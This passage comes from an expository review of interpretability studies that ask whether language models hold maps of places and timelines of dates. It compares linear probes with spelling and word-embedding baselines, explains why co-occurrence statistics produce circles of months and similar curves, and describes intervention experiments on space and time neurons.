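For the places and dates, Garg's simple description is a count of every sequence of two to four characters in a name, such as "li", "sb", "isb" and "lisb" in "Lisbon". Garg trained several standard prediction methods on these counts, using the same training names as Gurnee and Tegmark. Garg then picked the best method on a separate set of names and scored it on the original test names. The counts contain no outside knowledge, so the predictor's only information about the world is the coordinates and dates of the training names.

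The ceiling is harder to estimate. Nobody can work out where Lisbon is from the letters in "Lisbon" without already knowing something about the world, so no predictor fitted to these names could reveal how much the full input determines. Garg set the ceiling to 1, its highest possible value. With that choice, the largest Llama-2's score of 0.911 for world places becomes

$$U = \frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77.$$

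These are the results for all six datasets:

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Probe score, 7B | Probe score, 70B | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
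| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

A floor of 0.61 for world places is high for a method that was not trained on sentences. Some of it comes from names that state a region, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and some probably comes from endings typical of one language. The probes still recover most of what is left, so the world-scale result holds under this test.

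The New York City scores are not clearly above the floor, which is the score a predictor can reach from the spelling of the names alone. The floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The smallest model's score of 0.22 is below that interval, and the largest model's 0.36 is inside it. Many of the names include a borough or a number, and a predictor can learn roughly where those belong. The largest model may have improved only by making better use of the boroughs and numbers, though Gurnee and Tegmark took its improvement as a sign that still larger models might form maps of single cities. The comparison is slightly unequal because the spelling predictor could be nonlinear and the published probes were linear, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since Gurnee and Tegmark's own neural-network probes scored even lower on New York than their linear ones.

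Accounting for the floor changes the order of the date datasets. Songs, films and books have the lowest floor, perhaps because the test data contain only creators absent from the training data, so clues from one creator's titles can't help with another's. They also have the highest share of recovered headroom of any dataset, above world places. For headlines, the smallest model recovers only about a fifth of the headroom. The headlines run from 2010 to 2020, and one of them, "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", can be placed in 2020 without an internal timeline.

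Garg treats all these shares as approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive share, because the true ceiling may be less than 1, for instance when two places have the same name. But the published shares may also be too high, because a better spelling predictor could raise the floor, which would lower them.

Othello, a board game in which moves flip the opponent's discs, has a ceiling of exactly 1, which is rare, because the list of moves determines the board. A floor that records who placed each disc but ignores the flips is right on about 80% of squares. A linear probe that reads black and white discs from a model of the game is only 74% accurate, so it adds nothing. A linear probe that reads "mine" and "theirs" is 99% accurate and recovers 92% of the headroom.

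### Static embeddings of the same names

Spelling is a weak baseline in that it contains no information about how people use a name, such as the fact that "Lisbon" tends to appear near "Portuguese". Static word embeddings do contain this kind of information. Earlier researchers had recovered rough coordinates from them, but Gurnee and Tegmark noted that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They didn't test static embeddings on the names in their own datasets.

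A study by Barenholtz, first released in March 2026 and later revised, repeats published analyses of places, dates, pain and emotion using static embeddings in place of the model's activations. For places and dates, it uses the world places and historical figures from the original study, with the same split between training and test names and the same kind of linear probe. It represents each name by the average of its words' vectors from three standard sets (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). Each vector has 300 entries, less than a tenth as many as an activation in the smallest Llama-2 model.

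The static embeddings explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in year of death. Llama-2-7B's published scores were 88% for coordinates and 79% for year of death, so about half to three-quarters of what its probe explained was available without running a language model.

Spelling did slightly better than any of the three sets of embeddings, with 61% for places and 60% for historical figures. The test names differ slightly between the two studies because Barenholtz had to leave out names with no known words. The two baselines probably use partly different clues, and neither study combined them, so a baseline that used both spelling and word associations could well score higher than either.

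Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in a given part of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places were closer to the names of American universities, such as "Purdue" and "Baylor". Southern places were closer to "Mozambican" and "dengue". Although none of these words states a coordinate, a place's similarity to some of them correlated with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. The northern words included "theorem" and "Xerox", which Barenholtz does not try to explain.

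Averaging words has an obvious weakness. The average for "Paris Hilton" contains the vector for the city, and places that share a name have exactly the same vector. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, a set of embeddings with a separate vector for every Wikipedia article. Its training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are still static, since no network processes the name, but each belongs to one particular place or person. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. The table compares everything on the test names that have one:

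| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | $R^2$, year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

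For year of death, the entity vectors beat Pythia and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 in $R^2$. For places, they match Pythia in $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because $R^2$ depends on squared errors, a few very large misses can outweigh many good predictions, so Pythia must usually be closer than the entity vectors but occasionally much further off. Whether the entity vectors match Pythia therefore depends on the measure, and someone asking whether a model has a map may care more about the error for a typical place than about the worst errors.

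Llama-2 is clearly ahead on places by either measure. Half of its predictions fall within 758 kilometers of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometers for the entity vectors.

Most of a transformer's advantage over static embeddings comes from the processing in its layers, rather than from combining the tokens of a name. Barenholtz tested this by averaging the vectors that Llama-2 looks up for a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them. The average explained 53% of the variance in latitude and 60% in longitude, about the same as the static embeddings.

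### Knowing the country is nearly enough

To find out what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz built a predictor whose only input is the country a place is in. It predicts the average latitude and longitude of that country's places in the training data. This is the imaginary probe from Gurnee and Tegmark's objection to their own result, except that it is always given the correct country. Its $R^2$ is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the score of any Llama-2 model.

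The same predictor for centuries has an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, and a short calculation shows why. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their variance within it is $100^2/12 \approx 833$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 29 years. The standard deviation of the whole dataset is roughly 450 years. Knowing only the century therefore leaves

$$\frac{833}{450^2} \approx 0.004$$

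of the variance unexplained, in line with the 0.996 that Barenholtz measured. On this dataset, a model could have no idea who died first within any century and still get an almost perfect score.

The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model arranges places within a country or people within a century. Barenholtz measured this by subtracting each group's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating what remained. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Pythia's were 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe's were about 0.05. Within centuries, none of the three had a correlation above 0.12. Within continents, Llama-2's correlation for latitude was 0.80, but the predictor that uses only the country reached 0.92.

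Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Word associations should be good at this too. A map or timeline would also have to arrange places within each country and people within each century, and the models' lead is smallest there.

The study's appendix complicates this conclusion. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country labels, then trained a new probe on the rest. As expected, its $R^2$ on a world scale was no more than 0.01. But its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and to nearly 0.5 in Pythia. An ordinary probe gets its score by separating countries, because nearly all the variance is between them, and it seems to miss smaller differences that are present in the activations.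 When Barenholtz also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond the country, Llama-2's correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Averaged word vectors therefore lack most of this finer geographic information, at least in linear form.

The original US dataset, which Barenholtz did not analyze, also suggests that the models represent more about locations within a country than a world probe reveals. All its places are in one country, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.80, compared with a spelling floor of 0.46. Information about the state would probably be enough for a high score, though, so the result leaves open how much the models represent about locations within a state. There is no comparable evidence for historical figures. Removing the century labels left Llama-2's correlation within centuries at 0.13, and also removing the word vectors' contribution lowered it to 0.03.

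### Leaving out a continent

A predictor built from country averages can't place a country that was left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark had tested their probes by leaving out one country at a time, and the probes did much better than chance. Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, and every probe failed. For Llama-2-7B, the $R^2$ over all the left-out places was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the test places were chosen at random. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

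The two findings can be reconciled partly by the size of the held-out groups. The world dataset covers more than 200 countries and territories, so leaving one out removes less than 1% of the places on average. When France is left out, Spain, Belgium and Germany remain in the training data, and the probe only has to interpolate. The Americas contain 9,953 of the 32,603 places in the continent test, about 31%. Without them, the training data has almost no places west of the Azores apart from some Pacific islands. Llama-2's median longitude error for the held-out Americas was 152°, about the difference in longitude between Chicago and Pakistan.

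The studies also use different measures. Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity error ranks each prediction by how close it is to the true location compared with the other predictions, rather than measuring the distance. If a probe trained without Chile puts Santiago in the middle of Argentina, it is off by several hundred kilometers, but the proximity error stays low because only a small share of the world's places have predictions closer to Santiago. For Llama-2-7B, proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when a country was left out of training, which is still far better than chance. These probes tend to get the direction right and the distance wrong. That mistake adds little to proximity error, but $R^2$ penalizes it by the square of the distance.

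Barenholtz's scores are also harsher than they first appear. An $R^2$ of zero means doing as well as the average of all the places, including the left-out ones, and the probe never sees that average. If a continent contains a share $p$ of the places and its center is a distance $d$ from the overall average, then the average of the other continents is at a distance of

$$\frac{d}{1-p}$$

from it. For the Americas this is about $1.4d$, which roughly doubles the squared error. A probe that ignored the activations and always guessed the average of its training data would therefore score below zero. A negative $R^2$ in this test shows that a probe failed to generalize, but it does not mean that the activations were worse than useless.

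Dates follow the same pattern. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of about 7,000 people each and left out one period at a time. For the three middle periods, which cover the years 1151 to 1814, Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to its 101 years with a random split. The probe had training data on both sides of these gaps, as it did when Gurnee and Tegmark left out single centuries. For the earliest and latest periods, it had data on one side only, and the errors were 509 and 337 years. Over all five periods, the language models had a small advantage, with an $R^2$ of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while the static embeddings, including the entity vectors, were below zero.

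But missing data at the edges can't explain everything. Latitude in the Americas should have been fairly easy to predict, because the other continents cover nearly all the same latitudes. If the probe had found a single north–south direction in Llama-2, that direction should also have worked for Canada and Chile. Yet the probe's median latitude error in the Americas was 26.6°, compared with 19.1° for GloVe. In Asia its error was only 6.5°, compared with 12.0° for GloVe. A globe-shaped arrangement of places in the model could explain some of the longitude errors, but not this one, because latitude rises steadily along a globe's axis. The failure in the Americas is probably the strongest evidence in the study against a single world map that a linear probe can read, at least in a model of this size.

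### How fair is the comparison?

The entity vectors have two advantages over the language models. Each vector already stands for one specific place or person, while a model that reads "Dallas County" has to work out which one is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once the right place is known. This doesn't show that a language model gets its score in the same way.

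The names that have an entity vector are also easier for every method. Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ on places was about 0.90 for these names and about 0.70 for names without one. The gap was similar for the other methods Barenholtz could score on both groups, so the ranking is probably sound. But the scores in the comparison are higher than they would be on the full dataset.

Other limits make the baseline too weak. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, and GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens while Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion. Better word statistics might close more of the gap, so we can't attribute all of a model's lead over GloVe to a map. Barenholtz also didn't test any model larger than Llama-2-7B. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher in the original study, though its proximity error for left-out countries, 0.164, was hardly better than the small model's 0.170.

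Barenholtz argues that accurate probes, even on new names, can't distinguish an internal model of the world from associations between words, but does not conclude that language models lack such a model. Barenholtz suggests tests that could make the distinction, such as using places or people whose descriptions conflict with what their names suggest. For example, if a text describes a town called Moscow in Idaho, the name is associated with Russia, but a language model that has understood the text should place the town in the United States.

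## Why do word statistics alone produce maps and circles?

Static word embeddings contain a good deal of information about places and dates, although they are built without a map or a calendar. Writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, and adjacent months together more often than months half a year apart. A large enough table of how often words appear together therefore contains the layout of the map and the order of the months, and compressing the table into short vectors reveals both.

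### Cities in the news

The idea is older than large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the hypothesis that "cities that are located together are debated together". They used nearly 12 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. For each newspaper, they scored the similarity of every pair of 50 large US cities with latent semantic analysis, an early method that gives words similar vectors if they occur in similar paragraphs. They then turned each newspaper's scores into a map with multidimensional scaling, which places similar cities close together on a flat surface.

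The maps' correlations with the true map were 0.53, 0.28 and 0.43 respectively. Counting how often two cities appeared within five words of each other in a collection of a trillion words gave a correlation of 0.32. When 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a sheet of paper, their average latitudes and longitudes each had a correlation above 0.8 with the true values, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for the newspapers.

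The *Los Angeles Times* map had larger errors than the other two newspapers' maps in the West and smaller errors in the Midwest. Similarity scores didn't determine the orientation of any of the maps, because they fit a map and its mirror image equally well.

The approach works even for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) predicted the locations of cities in Middle-earth from co-occurrences of their names in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*.

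### From counts to coordinates

The exact shapes took longer to explain. Karkada and colleagues start from a table with one row and one column for each word. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the probabilities of the words themselves. The entry for the pair is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

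The logarithm on the right is a standard measure of association called pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often.

For 25,000 words, this table has 625 million entries. Word2Vec and similar methods in effect compress it: they look for a short vector for each word such that multiplying two words' vectors gives approximately the right entry. The best solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that assigns a number to every word and that keeps its shape when the table multiplies it, changing only in size. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. If $\phi_{i\mu}$ is word $i$'s number in pattern $\mu$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, the word's coordinates are

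$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

A vector with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 patterns with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. For a pattern of length 1, the eigenvalue equals

$$\lambda_\mu = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\phi_{i\mu}\,\phi_{j\mu},$$

which is large when words that often appear together have similar numbers. If neighboring places appear together, a pattern that changes slowly across the map therefore has a large eigenvalue, and a pattern that flips between neighbors has a small one. Compression keeps the slow patterns.

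### Four seasons on a circle

A table small enough to work out by hand shows how this produces a circle. Suppose that a season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons next to it, and 0.1 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

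Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, because the entries depend only on how far apart two seasons are. The table has four patterns:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The pattern with the eigenvalue 1.9 has the same value for every season, so subtracting the mean removes it. Scaling the two patterns with the eigenvalue 0.9 to length 1 and multiplying them by $\sqrt{0.9}$ puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. They are all the same distance from the center because the two eigenvalues are equal, and the eigenvalues are equal because the table's entries follow the same rule for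 every season.

The remaining pattern adds a third coordinate, which raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. This bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have found the same shape in language models' representations of the months and call it a Pringle, after the potato chip.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues call the property behind this example translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two words depends only on the distance between them in months, years or kilometers. They prove that for evenly spaced words on a cycle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves that repeat a whole number of times around it. The slowest pair gives the circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

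Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles. The slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other, and the next one bends back. Together they form an open, horseshoe-shaped curve. On a map, the waves run in two directions, and the places lie on a curved sheet. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with distance, faster waves always have smaller amplitudes.

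To check the assumption, the researchers counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The entries for pairs of months depended mostly on the interval between them and shrank roughly exponentially as the interval grew. A month paired with itself did not fit the curve, but this adds about the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the order of the patterns. The simplest version of the proof also requires that no eigenvalue be negative. About half of them are negative in Wikipedia, so the researchers derive the same shapes from a weaker assumption. The coordinates they predict are usually wrong in overall size, but the relative sizes and the frequencies of the waves are right.

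Two departures from symmetry are easy to understand. The curve of years has kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports an independent check on 17 million words of Wikipedia that kept only the 16% of occurrences of "may" that looked like the month. The interval between two months then explained 87% of the variance in the table. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

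Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle of months and curve of years in the representations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. "May" was out of place too when the prompt was only the month's name, but the distortion faded through the layers when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". A static embedding can't make that correction. The model also gave similar representations to years such as 1735 and 1835, because it processes numbers one digit at a time.

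For geography, the researchers built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centers. Its slowest-varying patterns, such as a gradient from one side of the country to the other, resembled those in word embeddings, a Google embedding model and Gemma. This evidence is weaker than the results for months because the researchers judged the match by eye and also chose the table's two constants by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

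### Why a probe needs few components

Gurnee and Tegmark had found that the dozen or so largest components of Llama-2's activations contain much of the information about space and time. The wave theory explains why a linear probe can succeed with so few: a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If $x$ is a position between −1 and 1 on a timeline whose ends meet, then

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \cdots\right).$$

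The $n$th wave explains a share $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the variance in $x$. The slowest wave explains 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first five explain 89%. Each sine comes with a cosine, so five waves take up ten components.

More generally, Karkada and colleagues prove that the share of variance left unexplained by $r$ components falls at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving this bound takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. Word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted rate.

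Waves may also explain some of the probes' failures. A weighted sum of waves that matches latitude across Europe, Africa and Asia doesn't have to match it in the Americas, where the waves have different values. When Barenholtz fitted a probe without the Americas, its latitudes there were far off. This failure looked like strong evidence against a single linear map, but a curved sheet could also produce it. Neither study tests this explanation.

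### Deleting every pair of months

The months form a circle even without data on how often they appear with each other. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries for pairs of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if the months appeared together only by chance. They left the rest of the table unchanged and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. They excluded "May" from the analysis because of its double meaning, and the other months still formed a circle in the right order. Multiplying the months' vectors together also gave values close to the deleted entries.

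Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Two winter months therefore have similar entries with thousands of other words, even if the table has no information about how often they appear together. The researchers describe this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favorite time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

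$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr],$$

where $K$ measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the hidden variable, and no longer a separate assumption. Every seasonal word also strengthens the same slow waves, so their eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. The deletion always affects the same 144 entries, and with enough seasonal words it hardly matters.

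Compression is essential because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could in principle reproduce every entry in the table, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors can encode few exceptions to the broad pattern, so the slow waves supply values in place of the zeros.

The researchers also kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs deleted, and recovered the correct order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" gave no clear order. The error fell roughly with the square root of the number of seasonal words. The result from the full vocabulary is more convincing, because the researchers had picked the seasonal words for their association with the months. In both cases they edited a table of counts and did not retrain a language model on text without those month pairs.

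### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same amount leaves the intervals between them unchanged. Other sets of words have other symmetries. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any group, which is a set of moves that can be combined and undone. If every move in the group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged when applied to all the words, the group determines which patterns the vectors can contain, and only the strength of each pattern depends on the text.

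They tested this on music by treating the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning them all upside down, which swaps major and minor, leaves the table nearly unchanged. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the variance in the table. The theory predicts that the strongest patterns form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys relate. The predicted positions of the 24 major and minor chords matched the actual ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

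For stars, the moves are rotations of the sky, and the corresponding waves are called spherical harmonics. The three slowest are the $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast. The theory therefore predicts finer patterns beyond the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in language models. Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the same activations and found these patterns in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the true angle between two objects explained 49% of the variance in how similar their activations were.

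They then looked for text that could produce such a sphere. General Wikipedia text did not. Across 17 million words, co-occurrence had a correlation of only 0.01 with closeness in the sky. Many star names, such as Peacock and Mimosa, mostly refer to other things. Of 24 old astronomy books, four had a significant correlation, all of them guides that lead the reader from one object to the next. Vectors from these four books, which total 131,000 words, placed 39 objects roughly on the correct sphere. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions.

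The researchers chose the books for this correlation, so it is not surprising that they found a rough sphere in them. They learned that such text exists and that a huge amount of general text can't replace it. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the books would give a sphere as accurate as Mistral's. A large model could easily have been trained on that much, but this doesn't show that the model's sphere came from that text. The model would also have to distinguish the star Peacock from the bird, which pooled counts can't do.

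Storan and colleagues acknowledge that most words have no obvious symmetry of this kind. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to concepts arranged in a hierarchy.

### From word embeddings to language models

All these theorems are about word embeddings, and a language model's layers could change the arrangement completely. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measured the average attention from each token to every other token across many texts. In models from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, these averages predicted how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer. A predictor built from co-occurrence did worse, though average attention was itself strongly correlated with co-occurrence.

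They also replaced every attention head in Pythia with its average. Early in training, this made no difference to how well the model predicted real text, but a gap appeared later and grew as training went on. Co-occurrence is therefore a reasonable explanation of the average arrangement of months or states in a model, but it explains much less of what the model does with a name in a particular sentence.

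### A by-product of text or a recovered world?

One reading of these results is that the geometry is a by-product of word statistics. Barenholtz suggests that the vectors may be organized by how words relate to one another rather than by what they refer to. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) likewise argues that geographical maps don't strictly require any spatial computation. The differences between the *Los Angeles Times* and *New York Times* results support this reading, since the cities' actual locations are the same for both newspapers. The kinks at the world wars also support it, since wartime years were no longer than other years.

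Louwerse and Zwaan interpret their result differently. They argue that writers know which cities are near each other, that this knowledge shapes what they write, and that a reader can recover some of it from the text. The deletion experiment is the best evidence for this view. The vectors still contained relations between months that the researchers had removed from the table, and the best explanation is the time of year, a variable the table never lists. Middle-earth's geography existed only in Tolkien's imagination and on his maps, but counting words still recovered part of it.

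Both sides can accept all the mathematics and agree that the geometry comes from the text, which has it because of the world. They disagree about whether the recovered variable is location or something that merely correlates with location, such as belonging to the same region in the news. The variable may also be coarser than the shape suggests. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that adding a clock time to a weekday moved it by at most 6° around the circle in a Llama model, although neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. That circle looks more like seven separate days than a continuous week.

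Researchers can distinguish the two readings by testing places where association and location conflict. London and New York are often mentioned together despite the ocean between them, while two towns on opposite sides of a closed border may rarely be. If a model's map consists of associations, it should place London too close to New York and the two towns too far apart. If the model has inferred the locations, its errors should show no such tendency. Context corrects the position of "May" in Gemma, and researchers could similarly test whether it straightens the kinks in the timeline at the war years.

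A stronger test would control the training text. Researchers could invent a town, state its location in a few sentences, and otherwise mention it only among the foods, surnames and weather of another continent. Co-occurrence statistics alone would put the town on the wrong continent. If a model put it in the stated location, the model would have used the meaning of those sentences, and word counts alone could not explain its map.

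## Do models use the geography that probes find?

To learn whether a model uses the map a probe finds, researchers have to change that map and check whether the model's answers about places change to match.

### What a push along latitude should do

A linear probe predicts a city's latitude as $\hat y = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the activation at the city's name, $w$ contains the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant. The smallest change to the activation that raises this prediction by $\delta$ degrees is a push along $w$:

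$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \hat y' = \hat y + \delta.$$

The evidence that a model uses the probe's direction must come from how later layers respond to the changed activation, because the change in the probe's own prediction follows from algebra. Milan is about 7° north of Palermo. If the model uses this direction to compare latitudes, it should answer that Palermo is north of Milan when Palermo's activation is changed to raise the predicted latitude by 10°, but not when it is raised by 3°. Both cities are in Italy, so a model that represented only countries would fail this test. The change also should not affect the model's answers to other questions about Palermo, such as what language people speak there.

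A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers need a baseline. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests a direction that separates one language from another inside a model, and compares changes along it with random changes of the same length. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with the latitude probe's direction $w$, so it hardly changes the predicted latitude.

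A random push may be too weak a comparison, though. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that a model's output is sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, which varies with the context. Random pushes mostly miss these directions, so a stronger comparison would be a push along a direction for something else the model represents, such as a city's population. The study also found that linear probes often pick directions with little effect on the output. Restricting the probes to sensitive directions improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced their accuracy at detecting a concept by only 3%. A push may therefore fail because the probe picked a poor direction.

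*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports clear evidence that TaxiGPT, a model of taxi rides, uses a circle in its activations that represents the direction from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. When the researchers set the circle to a direction of their choice, the taxi's next 12 moves followed that direction with a median deviation of 18°. When they removed the circle, the model still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. The evidence from general language models is less direct.

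### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose weights closely matched a probe's direction, and found some that tracked the location or date of every type of name in their datasets. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of the activation and, depending on the result, adds some amount of a fixed vector back. Nobody had trained the neurons they found on coordinates or dates, so the probe's labels can't have created them.

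One such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They then fixed the neuron at a series of values and compared the effect with that of nine other neurons from the same layer. Only this neuron could change the predicted digit for all three works they tried. Three works is a small sample, but later interventions on birth years and release dates support the same conclusion, so the causal evidence for dates is fairly good.

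The evidence is weaker for places. The researchers set each of two space neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia, and listed the ten passages where its next-token predictions worsened most. For one neuron, most were passages such as a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, where the loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the model gave the right word about one-seventh of its earlier probability ($e^{-1.97} \approx 0.14$). The other neuron mattered most for temperatures and tropical climate codes.

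These neurons clearly affect some geographic text. But the lists show only the ten worst cases from a large collection, without an average or a comparison neuron, and a neuron that represented "in Europe" would explain the first list as well as one for longitude. The same test also makes the time neuron's role less clear, because setting it to zero mostly hurt the prediction of song and album titles, and only two of the ten worst cases were digits of a year. Gurnee and Tegmark never changed a place's representation along the latitude direction itself.

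### Moving Tokyo toward Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to that test. They used two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters: DeBERTa-v2, which fills in missing words, and GPT-Neo, which predicts the next one. They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then changed a city's activation in small steps that lowered the probe's error $\mathcal L$:

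$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_t}.$$

Reversing the sign pushes the city away from its true location.

In their first experiment, a separate classifier predicted each city's country from the last layer. Pushing GPT-Neo's activations toward the true locations made the classifier more accurate, pushing them away made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. When the researchers pushed Tokyo's activations toward Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change its prediction. This shows that location information in the middle of the model reaches the last layer, but not that the model uses it, because the predictions came from a classifier the researchers had trained themselves.

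The second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own answers. The model had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in, while the researchers changed the layer 12 activation at the end of the city's name. Moving the activation 80 steps toward the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, whereas moving it 80 steps away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates hardly helped because the model was already close to its best.

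The two pushes may also have differed greatly in size. For a linear probe with squared error, each step multiplies the error $e$ in a coordinate by a constant factor:

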